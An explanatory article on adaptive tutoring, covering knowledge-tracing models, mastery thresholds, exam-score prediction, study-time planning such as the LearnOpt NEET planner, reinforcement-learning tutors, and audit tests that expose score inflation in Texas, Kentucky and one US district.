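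DKT predicted students' answers much better than BKT on the American data. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, DKT assigned the right one a higher probability of being correct 75% of the time, compared with 57% for BKT and 50% for chance. Even so, 0.80 wasn't a sensible threshold for DKT. BKT's decisions look doubtful too, because students moved on after an average of 1.4 questions, and raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 made almost no difference to how well they did afterwards.

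Meng and colleagues recommend choosing a new threshold whenever the model changes, based on how students perform after moving on, how much they practise and how many are held back. Yudelson and Koedinger (2013), in *Estimating the benefits of student model improvements on a substantive scale*, had similarly proposed measuring a better model by the wasted practice it avoids and the necessary practice it adds. Both approaches give a school more information than a small gain in next-answer accuracy does.

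### From answers to a predicted exam score

To predict an exam score, a tutor can add up a student's chances of answering each question likely to be on the exam. If the exam has 20 multiple-choice questions on the skill in the elimination example, the tutor predicts 17.7 right answers, whereas the correct guess rate would give 16.9. The error is less than one question because eliminating options works in the exam as well as in practice. If the exam required written answers and nobody could guess, the tutor would predict 17.6, whereas the justified prediction would be 15.5. A tutor can therefore predict a score well while misjudging what the student knows, as long as the exam resembles the practice.

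A tutor's errors in predicting scores on separate topics partly cancel in the total, unless they have a common cause. Suppose an exam has ten topics and the tutor's prediction for each is typically off by two questions. The predicted total will typically be off by about six questions if the errors are unrelated, but by 20 if they all have the same cause, such as a student's skill at eliminating options.

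Santa's older score predictor estimated the chance that a user would correctly answer each listening question in the bank, averaged these chances, and used a fitted curve to convert the average into a listening score. It did the same for reading and added the two scores. The newer predictor was a neural network, which would normally need many real exam scores for training, but Riiid had 1,815.

*Assessment Modeling* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company got round the shortage of real exam scores. Santa had recorded more than 131 million practice answers from about 780,000 students. The researchers hid some of the results and trained the network to predict whether each hidden answer was right and whether the student had finished in time. They then replaced the network's final layer and trained the whole network on the real scores, so that it could use what it had learned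 from practice answers to predict exam scores. The weak point is that the real scores came from users who chose to report them for a reward, and these users may differ from everyone else.

The newer predictor is off by an average of 50 points, which matters a great deal to someone who needs a minimum score. If its errors follow a bell curve centred on the true score, a user who needs 700 and has a predicted score of 720 has more than a one-in-three chance of falling short. She would be unwise to rely on the prediction and stop studying.

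Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Role of Intelligent Tutors in K-12 Education* (2025) reports a study of three products, a reading game used in Uganda and two American mathematics tutors. Researchers could use two to five hours of a student's activity to predict fairly well whether she would finish in the top or bottom fifth on an outside test months later, but they could not predict her exact score. The forecasts were about as good as forecasts from a separate test at the start, so a school could use them to find students who need help without using a lesson for testing.

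In Riiid's experiment with the two predictors, users who saw scores from the newer one answered more questions and bought full access more often. Lee and colleagues found that these users were also slightly more likely to finish the diagnostic test (65.9% against 64.9%) and to register (44.6% against 43.1%), and that they brought in more revenue on average ($3.23 per user against $2.83).

Lee and colleagues attribute these differences to the trust that an accurate score inspires. That is plausible, but one predictor may also have given lower scores than the other, and a user disappointed by their score may practise more or pay for help. The experiment did not measure whether students learned more, and the company has a commercial reason to improve its predictions whether or not they did, because it profits under either explanation.

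### Students who differ from the average

Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) usually has one learning rate per skill, fitted to all students together. When Corbett and Anderson introduced the method, they warned that a shared rate would give strong students too much practice and weak students too little. Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, measured the effect by simulation. They created slow learners, with a 5% chance of learning a skill from each question, and fast learners, with a 30% chance. A model fitted to an equal mix of the two had a learning rate of about 10%.

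They then used that model to decide when each simulated student could stop practising. It stopped 5.5% of slow learners before they had learned the skill, compared with 0.3% of fast learners. A threshold of 0.95 allows an error rate of about 5%, so for any one skill the slow learners' rate is close to what the designers intended. But over a course of 20 such skills, a slow learner would miss about one on average, and most fast learners would miss none.

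Simpler rules can do worse. When Doroudi and Brunskill required three right answers in a row, the rule stopped 10.3% of slow learners too early, compared with 0.9% of fast ones. Requiring five in a row nearly eliminated the problem, but students who had already learned the skill did about ten unnecessary questions each. Giving everyone the same fixed amount of practice was far less efficient than BKT. Students would have had to answer about 46 unnecessary questions on average to make the gap between slow and fast learners as small as it was with BKT.

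Fitting separate models for slow and fast learners nearly closed the gap, but only when the simulated students learned in the way BKT assumes. When the students improved gradually instead, even separate models ended practice for slow learners at a 45% chance of answering the next question correctly, and for fast learners at a 56% chance. Both groups stopped far too early because BKT had treated partial knowledge as full knowledge with a high slip rate.

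Data from real students show a milder version of the same pattern. Stinar, Lee and colleagues, in *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, examined records from 8,549 users of MATHia, an American mathematics tutor. In the 2021–22 data, a model fitted to all students slightly overestimated how often weaker readers would answer correctly and slightly underestimated the rest. The weaker readers got 68.7% of first answers right, while the model predicted 70.8% on average. The other students got 77.6% right, and the model predicted 75.2%.

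The differences were larger for some skills. The model predicted less mastery for weak readers on 36 of the 50 most common skills, and the gap was 26 percentage points on one skill involving exponents. Stinar and colleagues call this bias, though part of it reflects real differences in how often students answered correctly. The more practical concern is that a student may have got a problem wrong because she couldn't follow its wording, in which case more practice with exponents won't help much. Stinar and colleagues suggest estimating reading as a separate skill on questions that depend on it.

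Some students practise a skill repeatedly without ever mastering it. Researchers call this wheel-spinning, after a 2013 paper by Beck and Gong. BKT is poorly suited to recognising it because it assumes that every student has the same chance of learning from each question, however many they have already failed. With a learning rate of 0.10, it predicts that 12% of students who start without a skill will still lack it after 20 questions, and fewer than 1% after 50. But a student who is missing a prerequisite may have almost no chance of learning from any of these questions, and a tutor that waits for BKT's estimate of mastery to reach 0.95 will keep assigning more.

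About 13% of the Rori lessons that Zhang and colleagues analysed ended with a mastery estimate below 0.30, usually after ten questions. After these lessons, students got 53% of questions right in the next lesson, compared with 83% after lessons that ended at 0.98 or above.

One remedy is to limit how long a student can be stuck. ALEKS, a learning system used mainly for mathematics, suggests another topic after five wrong answers in a row (Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues, *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds*). Moving on without mastery isn't always harmful. In *Mastery Learning in Practice*, Israni, Sales and Pane (2018) studied records from a large randomised trial of an algebra tutor and found that students often left sections they hadn't mastered. Students did this much more often in the second year, when the tutor's effect on learning was larger. Other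 things also changed between the two years, so this doesn't prove that moving on helped, but it is a reason not to apply the mastery threshold rigidly.

Raising the threshold for everyone can leave weak students further behind. In Meng and colleagues' comparison, cases involving the strongest quarter of students reached the threshold up to 3.26 times as often as those involving the weakest quarter. Students who passed a stricter threshold performed better afterwards, partly because fewer weak students were among them. A school that looked only at the students who moved on could mistake this for better teaching.

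### Saving needless practice

Tracing can also show that students are practising too much. In 2007 Cen, Koedinger and Junker used records from a geometry tutor to find skills that students practised too much or too little. LearnLab's *Using learning curves to optimize problem assignment* reports that students made errors on about 12% of their first attempts to find the area of a rectangle, and after 18 attempts they still made errors on 8%. For trapezoids the error rate began at 76% and was still 40% after six attempts, which was the most practice any student received. The tutor was giving plenty of practice on rectangles and too little on trapezoids.

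The researchers adjusted the tutor's parameters and compared the new version with the old one in a high school. Students using the new version spent about 22 minutes (12%) less on the material, and the two groups' scores did not differ significantly on a test soon afterwards or on a second test two weeks later. Matayoshi and colleagues note that the faster group did slightly worse on the later test. That difference could easily have been due to chance, but the experiment does not rule out a small loss of retention.

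Later research has found that tutors could save more practice time, but also that extra practice can have some benefit. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that over-practice can take up to 58% of students' practice in an unoptimised system. Yet in their own data, students who finished a Rori lesson with a knowledge estimate of at least 0.98 scored about 4 percentage points higher in the next lesson than students who finished between 0.95 and 0.98, after adjusting for differences between students and questions. Students were not randomly assigned to these levels, so some of the difference may reflect ability that the adjustment missed.

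Matayoshi and colleagues did randomise the threshold. Between April 2023 and November 2024, ALEKS assigned a low threshold to a random 5% of the topics students began and a high threshold to another 5%. Students could meet the low threshold with two right answers in a row and the high one with three. ALEKS later retested some of these topics. Students who had met the high threshold were less likely to have forgotten the topic, but the advantage shrank over time. The extra question is therefore more useful to a student whose exam is next week than to one whose exam is months away.

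## Dividing study hours by expected points

A tutor that ranks topics by marginal score return can build a study plan by giving the next hour to the top-ranked topic, then ranking the topics again, until the hours run out. Under fairly simple conditions, no other plan has a higher expected score. Although this is easy to prove, it is much harder to estimate the numbers the tutor needs, especially how fast a particular student will learn a particular topic.

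### The equal-returns rule

Suppose a student's plan includes an hour of algebra that would add 0.5 points, while one more hour of geometry would add 0.9. She should swap them and gain 0.4 points. As she moves more time from algebra to geometry, each extra hour of geometry adds less and each hour taken from algebra loses her more points. She should stop when an hour would add the same number of points in either subject, because no further swap would help.

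The same argument works for any number of topics. The tutor keeps giving time to the topic where the next hour would add the most points, until the hours run out. By then, another hour would add the same number of points in every topic she is studying, and no more than that in any topic she skips. If *g*(*h*) is the number of points that *h* hours on a topic would add, the slope *g*′(*h*) equals the same number, *λ*, for every topic she studies, and *g*′(0) is at most *λ* for every topic she skips. One extra hour before the exam would also add *λ* points, so she can use *λ* to estimate roughly how many points she would lose by taking an evening off.

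The rule assumes that each hour on a topic adds fewer expected points than the one before, that the student can split study time into small amounts, and that studying one topic doesn't change how fast she learns another.

### Twenty hours before an exam

In a simple model of learning, the number of points a student is missing on a topic falls at a constant proportional rate. If she starts out missing *M* points and the rate is *k* per hour, *h* hours of study will add *M*(1 − e^(−*kh*)) points. By then, she will be gaining *kM*e^(−*kh*) points per hour.

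She has 20 hours and three topics to choose from:

- Algebra is worth 40 points. She earns 40% of them, so she is missing 24, and the missing share shrinks at a rate of 0.05 an hour. Her return starts at 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 points an hour.
- Geometry is worth 20 points. She earns half of them, so she is missing 10, and the rate is 0.20. Her return starts at 2 points an hour.
- Fractions are worth 5 points. A six-hour block would lift her from 30% to 90%, which adds 3 points, or 0.5 an hour.

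The tutor assigns geometry first because she learns it four times as fast as algebra, although she has fewer points to gain there. After about two and a half hours, the return on geometry has fallen to 1.2 points per hour, the same as algebra. The tutor then assigns four hours of algebra for every hour of geometry, which keeps the two returns equal as both fall. By the end of the 20 hours, she has spent about 6 on geometry and 14 on algebra, and another hour of either would add about 0.6 points.

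| Plan | Geometry | Algebra | Fractions | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split between two topics | 10 hours | 10 hours | None | 18.1 |
| Equal returns | 6 hours | 14 hours | None | 19.1 |
| Best plan that includes fractions | 5 hours | 9 hours | 6 hours | 18.0 |

The tutor gives fractions no time because the six hours would add 3 points there and about 4 points elsewhere. That is the right decision for the score, assuming that knowing fractions wouldn't speed up her algebra. But she will still get only 30% of the fractions questions right, and nobody will notice this from her total, which will rise by 19 points. A tutor can show such gaps by listing the topics it has given no time and why.

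With 28 hours instead of 20, the fractions block would be worth including, because each extra hour on the other two topics would by then add even fewer points. A tutor that ranks topics only by what the next hour would add might still miss it. If most of the 3 points come near the end of the block, the first hour of fractions adds almost nothing and never reaches the top of the ranking. When a topic's points come late, the tutor has to compare whole blocks of study.

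The gain from optimising is modest in this example. Any plan with between 4 and 8 hours of geometry comes within half a point of the best one, and dividing the time between algebra and geometry in proportion to their exam weights would yield 19.0 points. This shortcut does worse for a student with uneven knowledge. If she already earned 90% of the algebra points, the best plan would be about 12 hours of geometry, 2 of algebra and the six-hour fractions block, which would gain about 3 points more than the shortcut. A student who knows the exam's weights and her own weak topics can therefore get most of the benefit by working out a plan by hand.

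### LearnOpt

LearnOpt, the NEET planner that Bose and Thomas published in June 2026, is a useful version of the method to examine because they released its formulas, code and data. It describes each topic with three numbers. Relevance, *R*, is how often the topic has come up in past papers. Mastery, *m*, runs from 0 to 1, and *D* is the topic's difficulty. From these it calculates what a topic is worth and what it costs:

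- The value is *R*(1 − *m*), so a topic is worth more if the exam asks about it often and the student knows little of it.
- The cost is *D*(1 − *m*)^*α*, so a topic takes longer if it is hard and the student has a lot left to learn. The exponent *α* sets how quickly the cost falls as she learns.

The software then picks the set of topics with the highest total value that can be studied in the time available. Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem, after the task of filling a bag of limited size with the most valuable objects. LearnOpt also can't select a topic without its prerequisites, which it infers from the order of textbook chapters and a language model's output. The plan can therefore include a rarely examined topic if a valuable one depends on it. LearnOpt solves the problem with an optimisation program from Google, and does so again after each study session, when Bayesian knowledge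 tracing has updated the mastery estimates.

Unlike the equal-returns rule, this planner either selects a whole topic or leaves it out. It counts the hours needed to close the entire gap in a topic, so it cannot assign 6 hours of geometry and stop. In the 20-hour example, closing even 90% of the gap in algebra would take 46 hours. A planner that treated algebra as a single item would therefore have to leave it out, and the student would lose her largest source of points. Dividing the syllabus into small topics reduces this problem.

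The exponent *α* also affects which topics the planner prioritises. If *α* equals 1, a topic's value and cost fall in proportion as the student learns, so its value per unit of cost is *R*/*D*, however much she knows. Above 1, the planner prioritises topics she has nearly mastered, and below 1, those she knows least. Bose and Thomas calibrate *α* from ratings of difficulty, but records of how long students took to learn each topic would be a better basis.

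They also offer a simpler return-on-investment score for quick recommendations, *N*(1 − *m*)/*D*, where *N* is the number of past questions on the topic. If *D* measured learning time properly, this would be the return on the first hour of study. In the worked example it would give geometry 2.0 and algebra 1.2, as before. But it doesn't indicate when to stop studying a topic. A student who ranked her topics once and spent all 20 hours on the top one would gain 9.8 points, about half of what she could have gained. The score works only if she recalculates it after every session.

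The difficulty ratings are a weak substitute for learning time. A language model rates each question from 1 to 5, and a topic rated 4 doesn't necessarily take four times as long as one rated 1. The sample query that Bose and Thomas released also selects only topics with mastery below 0.5. It would leave out geometry in the worked example, where the student earns exactly half the points, even though geometry is the best use of her first hour.

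### Weighting the kind of question

LearnOpt's main innovation is to consider question types as well as topics. Bose and Thomas sorted their 1,496 NEET questions into five types: recalling a fact, applying an idea to a new case, combining topics, calculating, and eliminating false statements. The planner multiplies each topic's relevance by the share of the whole exam that the topic's usual question type makes up. In the value formula, it also replaces the student's mastery of the topic with her mastery of that question type.

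This is a doubtful way to maximise the score. Suppose two topics have each appeared in ten past questions, which all require elimination in the first topic and calculation in the second. Elimination makes up 27.1% of the questions in the data and calculation 4.5%, so the first topic gets six times the weight of the second. But all NEET questions carry the same marks, so the two sets of ten are worth the same. The weighting would make sense if practising elimination in one topic made a student better at it in all the others.

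In a small exercise in the paper, Thomas, who was preparing for NEET, labelled ten real questions without seeing the language model's categories. Thomas labelled all ten as recall, including five that the model had labelled as elimination. Someone who has drilled the format treats a question with five statements as five facts to check. Bose and Thomas conclude that readiness for such questions depends on knowing more facts, not on a separate skill of elimination. Ten labels from one person are weak evidence against the assumption behind the weights.

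The weighting made little difference. Bose and Thomas compared plans with and without it for three students, each with 150 hours to study. One was Thomas, who had rated 18 biology topics, and the other two were invented, with opposite strengths. The weighting changed one of the top five topics for Thomas, one for the first invented student and none for the second. In Thomas's plan, a chemistry topic replaced a microbe topic that Thomas hadn't yet studied.

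One reason for the small effect is that the planner knew little about the students. Only 28.2% of the questions matched any of the 18 rated topics, and the planner assumed a neutral level of mastery for the rest. The ratings came from the students, so they may have been inaccurate. Chung, who led the Taipei trial of an adaptive Python course, told The Hechinger Report that "students usually don't know what they don't know".

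Bose and Thomas list self-reported mastery among LearnOpt's limits. They also say that they tested the planner only in simulation, without measuring any student's results, and that maximising the score may not serve deeper learning. LearnOpt shows how to build such a planner, but not whether a student who follows its plan will score higher than one who works through the textbook.

LearnOpt's design builds on a patent held by Embibe, an education company, for a system called the Personalised Achievement Journey. According to Bose and Thomas, Embibe's system selects the relevant part of a map of more than 75,000 concepts, filters the study material by the learner's behaviour and past attempts, and searches for the best path through what remains. People curated that map by hand. LearnOpt keeps the basic mathematics but uses a language model to build the map from public exam papers, and it relies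 on self-ratings where Embibe uses records of behaviour. This makes it cheap enough for two independent researchers to build, but it has much less information about each student.

### When the exam changes

Past papers are a guide to the next exam only while examiners keep setting similar questions. In NEET, elimination questions were more common in 2023 and 2024 than in 2016 to 2021, while direct recall questions, already rare at 4 to 6%, fell to between 2 and 3%.

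To check that this wasn't chance, Bose and Thomas shuffled the year labels on the questions 10,000 times and measured the difference between the two periods after each shuffle. Only about 5 shuffles produced a difference as large as the real one. Labelling errors are a more serious worry, because two language models agreed on only 68% of a sample of 74 questions. But they agreed much more often on elimination, where the main change occurred.

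The likely cause is a cut to the school syllabus in 2023, which removed whole chapters from the textbooks that NEET draws on. With fewer topics left, examiners may have tested each one more thoroughly. The timing doesn't fit perfectly, because elimination questions had already peaked in 2023 and the exam authority revised NEET's own syllabus for 2024. Bose and Thomas call the explanation plausible but not established.

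A planner with out-of-date weights can waste a lot of study time. If the examiners in the 20-hour example made geometry worth 40 points and algebra 20, with everything else unchanged, the old plan would gain 20.0 points. The best plan for the new exam would give about 10 hours to geometry, 4 to algebra and 6 to fractions, and gain 22.5. The 2.5-point loss is more than twice what the student gained by optimising for the original exam.

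Bose and Thomas suggest measuring how much each new exam paper differs from recent ones and, after a large change, recalculating the weights from the newer papers alone. This requires full question papers. They tried to add 180 questions from 2025 but could find only short summaries of them. Two language models labelled these summaries the same way just 31% of the time, so Bose and Thomas left that year out. Weights also need to come from the exam the student will take. In physics, questions that combine topics made up 52% of the NEET sample and 78% of a small sample from JEE Advanced, an entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges.

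LearnOpt's relevance figures depend on topics, which can vary from year to year even when the mix of question types is steady. The language model gave the 1,496 questions 956 different topic labels, an average of fewer than two questions per label over nine years. A topic that came up three times looks three times as relevant as one that came up once, but the difference may be due to chance.

### Topics that look better than they are

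An optimiser makes this kind of luck more harmful because it picks the highest estimates, and some of those are high by mistake. Suppose ten topics would each add exactly 1 point an hour, and the tutor's estimates are typically off by 0.3 in either direction. Although each estimate is right on average, the highest of the ten will average about 1.46. The tutor picks that topic, and on average overestimates the student's gain by nearly half a point an hour.

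She loses nothing in that case, since all the topics were equally good. Now suppose the true returns also differ, with an average of 1 point an hour and a standard deviation of 0.3. The topic with the highest estimate will appear to offer about 1.65 points an hour but will actually offer about 1.33. The ranking is still useful, because a topic chosen at random would offer only 1 on average, but half of the top topic's apparent advantage over that average is error.

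The damage is worse when the tutor has more data on some topics than on others, because uncertain estimates are more likely to be extreme and therefore to rank highest. Suppose the tutor estimates a return of 1.8 for probability from three answers, with a typical error of 0.6, and a return of 1.5 for percentages from fifty answers, with a typical error of 0.15. If it ignores the errors, it will have the student study probability.

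The standard correction pulls each estimate towards the average for all topics, and pulls uncertain estimates harder. The tutor keeps a fraction *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²) of the estimate's distance from the average, where *s* is the standard deviation of true returns and *e* is the typical error. With *s* at 0.3, it keeps 20% of that distance for probability and 80% for percentages. The corrected returns are 1.16 for probability and 1.40 for percentages, so percentages should come first.

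Large errors are most likely in the learning rates, since a tutor has to guess how fast a student will learn something she hasn't yet studied. Suppose that in the 20-hour example the tutor puts her algebra rate at 0.05, but the true rate is 0.02. The tutor gives algebra 14 hours and predicts a gain of 19.1 points, but she gains 12.8. The best plan would have given 8 hours to geometry, 6 to algebra and 6 to fractions, for a gain of 13.7 points. The mistake lowers her score by less than a point, but the prediction is more than 6 points too high, so she could fail if she was counting on it to pass.

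A tutor that updates its estimates during the course will detect this error, because her answers during algebra practice will show how slowly she is learning. The opposite error can last until the exam. If the tutor underestimates the return on a topic, perhaps because it has counted lucky guesses as mastery, it assigns no practice and so collects no answers that could correct the estimate. Asking an occasional question on each neglected topic guards against this and takes little time.

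Some errors come from how the return is defined. Choi and colleagues, working on Santa, trained a model to predict whether a student who had got an exercise wrong and received feedback would get the same exercise right on review. They treat that probability as the student's expected marginal gain in knowledge. The data are easy to collect, but a student can pass the review by remembering that the answer was C. A tutor that maximised this probability would favour exercises with memorable answers, and correcting for random error would not prevent this.

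### Learning a policy by trial and error

The equal-returns rule works badly when one exercise prepares the student for another, because the most useful exercise may add nothing to her score right away. Reinforcement learning is a way of planning further ahead. The software tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually learns which actions lead to the largest total reward. In a tutor, the action is usually the next exercise, and the reward might be the rise in a student's predicted score by the end of a session. The software learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next exercise based on the student's record so far.

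*Personalized Education with Ranking Alignment Recommendation* (Liu, Liu and Long, 2025) gives the example of a pupil who wants to learn basic arithmetic but can't yet count reliably. A good policy starts her on counting, although her target doesn't include it, because she will then learn more from the arithmetic exercises.

In 1960 Ronald Howard, a pioneer of the mathematics behind this approach, proposed using computers to tailor the order of teaching. His student Richard Smallwood tested a policy on real learners two years later. In 1972 the psychologist Richard Atkinson applied the approach to German vocabulary. His model put each word in one of three states: unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned. The program chose whichever word was most likely to become permanently learned, and Atkinson judged the program by a delayed test.

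By the end of 2018, researchers had published about 40 controlled experiments with such policies. In more than half, the learned policy beat every alternative. Most of these successes involved simple material, such as vocabulary lists, where learning one item doesn't affect the next. With material of this kind, the learned policies won in 11 of 14 experiments. Where topics built on one another, as they do in most exam syllabuses, no learned policy beat every alternative. Many of the winning policies had also been compared with weak alternatives, such as exercises in random order.

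### Simulated students and real ones

Reinforcement learning needs a great many attempts, and most of its early choices are bad. Liu and colleagues point out that training on real students would take too long and that the bad choices could harm the students' learning. Like many researchers in the field, they therefore trained and tested their software on simulated students.

Liu and colleagues' results depended heavily on the simulator. They built two from the same records of the online platform Junyi Academy, using a different knowledge-tracing model for each. After 200 exercises, a standard reinforcement-learning method closed 52.5% of the gap between the students' starting mastery and full mastery in one simulator, and 0.7% in the other. Their own method closed 71.6% and 1.9%, respectively.

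Even the ranking of the methods changed between simulators, so a company could pick the one in which its product does best. After 30 exercises in a simulator with hand-written rules, an older method called CSEAL had closed 47.6% of the gap, compared with 11.3% for the standard method. In the more responsive of the two Junyi simulators, CSEAL closed 1.9% and the standard method 29.3%.

The two Junyi simulators are meant to represent the same students, so at least one of them must be badly wrong about how those students learn. The underlying knowledge-tracing models were built to predict answers, using records of students who did exercises in the usual order. They may do this well without capturing what would happen if students practised something else. A policy in training will try thousands of unusual orders, and if the simulator wrongly predicts large gains from one of them, the policy will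 learn to use it. This is the same problem as with overestimated topics, on a larger scale.

Simulators can also leave something out entirely. In *PedagoReLearn*, Hallmark (2026) trained a policy to choose between teaching, quizzing and reviewing. The policy lost 1 point for every step and gained 1 for each right quiz answer and 500 when the simulated student had mastered everything. It learned to reach full mastery in 25 or 26 steps, compared with 37 for a fixed rotation of the three activities. It chose quizzes 36 to 39% of the time and reviews about 30%, while the rotation gave each a third.

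Hallmark attributes the small tilt towards quizzes to their immediate reward. Reviews fell behind because they served no special purpose for the simulated students, who never forgot anything. This matters because real students forget, and a policy trained this way has had no chance to learn when they need a reminder.

Scheduling software can instead learn from real students while they study. *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* (2020) describes an online course that did this. The software chose each learner's next activity from her pre-test score and her work so far, and adjusted its policy according to how learners did on a test at the end. This avoids the errors of a simulator, but the policy has very little data to draw on for the early learners, and it will still learn whatever raises scores on that particular test.

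For the Taipei trial, Chung and colleagues built and calibrated their model of learning using data from a pilot with real students in the summer of 2024. In the main trial, the software kept a set of hypothetical learners for each student, who differed in starting level, learning speed and the highest level they could reach. After each problem, it gave more weight to the learners whose behaviour resembled the student's. It then simulated many possible sequences of problems, found the one with the best predicted result and assigned only the first problem in it. When the student finished that problem, the software repeated the calculation.

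Students could resubmit their code until it worked, so marking it right or wrong was not a good enough signal. A language model therefore read each student's successive versions and counted only the attempts that changed how the program worked, ignoring corrected typos.

Several features limited the harm that an inaccurate model could do. The software chose only among four difficulty levels. Every student had to complete at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems in each module, whatever the algorithm recommended. The software also updated its plan after every problem, so a bad prediction affected only one problem.

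The benefit went mainly to beginners, who scored 0.215 SD higher than beginners with the fixed sequence. Among students who already knew some Python, the difference was close to zero (0.008 SD). The estimate for all students, 0.15 SD, has a standard error of 0.067, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.28 SD. Chung and colleagues equate 0.15 SD with six to nine months of schooling, assuming that students normally gain 0.20 to 0.30 SD in a year. Chung told the Fort Worth Star-Telegram that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate", and it is generous for a course that lasted five months.

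The two groups completed almost the same number of problems, but students with the adaptive sequence spent longer on the platform and made more attempts. Statistically, this extra effort accounts for nearly all the gain in exam scores. Effort wasn't randomly assigned, so the analysis can't prove that it caused the gain. If it did, the algorithm may have helped mainly by keeping beginners at a level where they were willing to persist. A planner like LearnOpt, which treats the hours required as fixed, doesn't represent this effect.

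## Checking whether a higher score means more knowledge of the subject

A planner like LearnOpt measures a student's progress in exam points. A student who follows its plan and gains 19 points may have learned a lot of mathematics or only a little. Researchers can't tell which from the exam score alone, so they use an audit test, a second test of the same domain that nobody prepared for. If audit scores rise about as much as exam scores, the gain is probably real. If they rise much less, the exam scores may be inflated, but there are other possible reasons, which researchers have argued about since the late 1980s.

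### Four ways of teaching to a test

Teachers can fit their lessons to a test in ways that differ a great deal in how much students learn. Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, distinguish four:

- teaching test-taking skills, such as when to guess
- aligning lessons with the state's standards, the official list of what students in each grade should learn
- favouring the standards that the test predictably covers
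- copying the format in which the test presents a skill

A state that publishes standards wants teachers to align their lessons with them. This becomes a problem when the test covers only some of the standards and teachers can tell which. Jennings and Bearak analysed results for individual questions on mathematics and English tests in three states. The tests repeatedly covered some standards and consistently left others out. In New York, four standards accounted for more than half of the points. Students did better on standards that had carried more points in earlier years, as one would expect if teachers had concentrated on them. This evidence is indirect because it comes from test results rather than classrooms, and examiners may favour standards that teachers would stress anyway.

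A predictable exam of this kind can inflate scores quickly. Suppose a course has 20 equally important standards, but the exam gives 13 points to each of four standards and 3 points to each of the other sixteen. A student who can answer half the questions on every standard scores 50. A tutor that ranks standards by marginal score return has her study the four 13-point standards until she can answer 90% of the questions on them. Her exam score rises by about 21 points, to 71. She has learned something, but on an audit test that weighted all 20 standards equally, her score would rise by only 8 points, from 50 to 58.

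When practice copies a test's format, a high score can hide a gap in students' understanding of a single skill. In an example from the education researcher Lorrie Shepard, 86% of students added decimals correctly when the test set out the numbers vertically, the layout they were used to, but 46% did when the numbers were side by side. To add 3.2 and 0.45 from a horizontal line, a student has to know what each digit is worth so that she can line up the decimal points, which the vertical layout does for her. If the same kinds of students answered both versions, at least 40% of them could do the vertical sum but not the horizontal one.

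Teachers didn't necessarily cause the gap, because the horizontal version may be harder for anyone. But the gap shows that a good result in one format can reveal little about the skill. A tutor that used only vertical practice problems would still record a high mastery estimate for "adding decimals".

### An audit in one school district

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) carried out an early audit in a large, poor American city school district, reported in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*. They agreed not to name the district or its tests. Until 1986, the district gave its third-graders a commercial multiple-choice test, which they call Test C. It then switched to a similar one, Test B, and published each school's results.

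The publishers report scores as grade equivalents. A score of 4.3 is typical of a pupil three months into fourth grade, and 3.7 is typical in the spring of third grade. In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 on Test C in 1986 and 3.7 when the district introduced Test B the next year. By 1990 the median had risen to 4.3. Anyone following the published results would have concluded that the district had recovered.

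In 1990 the researchers gave the old Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. For four years, teachers had had no reason to prepare pupils for it. The median school scored 3.8, about four months below its level in 1986. Test C's national averages were seven years older than Test B's, so the researchers converted the scores to newer averages to make the comparison fairer. This lowered the figure to 3.7, about six months below the median school's score on Test B in the same year.

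Pupils who took both tests showed the same difference in mathematics. The median pupil ranked above 67% of pupils nationally on Test B and above 51% on Test C. In vocabulary, the figures were 48% and 35%. In reading, the results on the two tests differed little, perhaps because Test B reading scores had hardly risen since 1987, so there was little gain that could have been inflated.

Schools varied widely around the averages. In mathematics, five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B, and one scored more than three years lower. Published results could have badly misled a parent comparing schools.

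### Texas, Kentucky and the national assessment

Later audits of whole states mostly used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that a sample of students takes every few years. Each student answers only some of a large pool of questions, and neither students nor schools receive individual results, so teachers have little reason to prepare students for it.

Scores on the Texas state test, the TAAS, had risen so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Students had to pass the test to graduate from high school, and the results affected teachers' appraisals. The state released the questions after each exam, and the next year's looked much like them. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the gains with those on NAEP, a national test. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the TAAS rose by 0.31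 to 0.49 SD, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 SD for white students and 0.15 SD for students of colour, close to the national trend.

Results were better in fourth-grade mathematics. Texas students gained 0.25 to 0.43 SD on NAEP between 1992 and 1996, well above the national improvement, so they had almost certainly learned more mathematics. Their TAAS gains over an overlapping period were even larger. Score inflation and real learning can occur together, and one use of an audit test is to give an idea of how much of a gain reflects real learning.

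The two tests also showed opposite trends in the gap between white and black students, which shrank substantially on the TAAS but grew slightly on NAEP. By 1998 the gap was about twice as large on NAEP as on the TAAS. Klein and colleagues suggest that schools with many poor and minority students may have spent more time on narrow test preparation. They also note that the TAAS was too easy for some students, which would have narrowed the gap by holding down the highest scores. But an easy test would also have held down the average gain, so it cannot explain why scores rose faster on the TAAS.

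The researchers also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Individual students who did well on the TAAS mathematics test tended to do well on a mathematics test with open-ended questions (a correlation of 0.46). Averaging scores by school normally strengthens such a correlation, but here it fell to 0.02, so a school's TAAS average did not predict its average on the other test. The three additional tests agreed closely with one another about which schools were strong. The 20 schools were not a representative sample, and Klein and colleagues draw no conclusions about the rest of Texas. Still, large differences in how much schools drilled for the TAAS would produce this result.

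Another team at RAND, the research institute where Klein worked, had just praised Texas for its NAEP results, as Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* recounts. The two findings are compatible because a state can do better on NAEP than similar states while its own test exaggerates the improvement.

Klein and colleagues also list Kentucky among the places where researchers had found inflated scores. The state had reported large gains on a new test, KIRIS, and RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* examined how much of those gains represented real learning. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) found that teachers attributed their schools' early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge.

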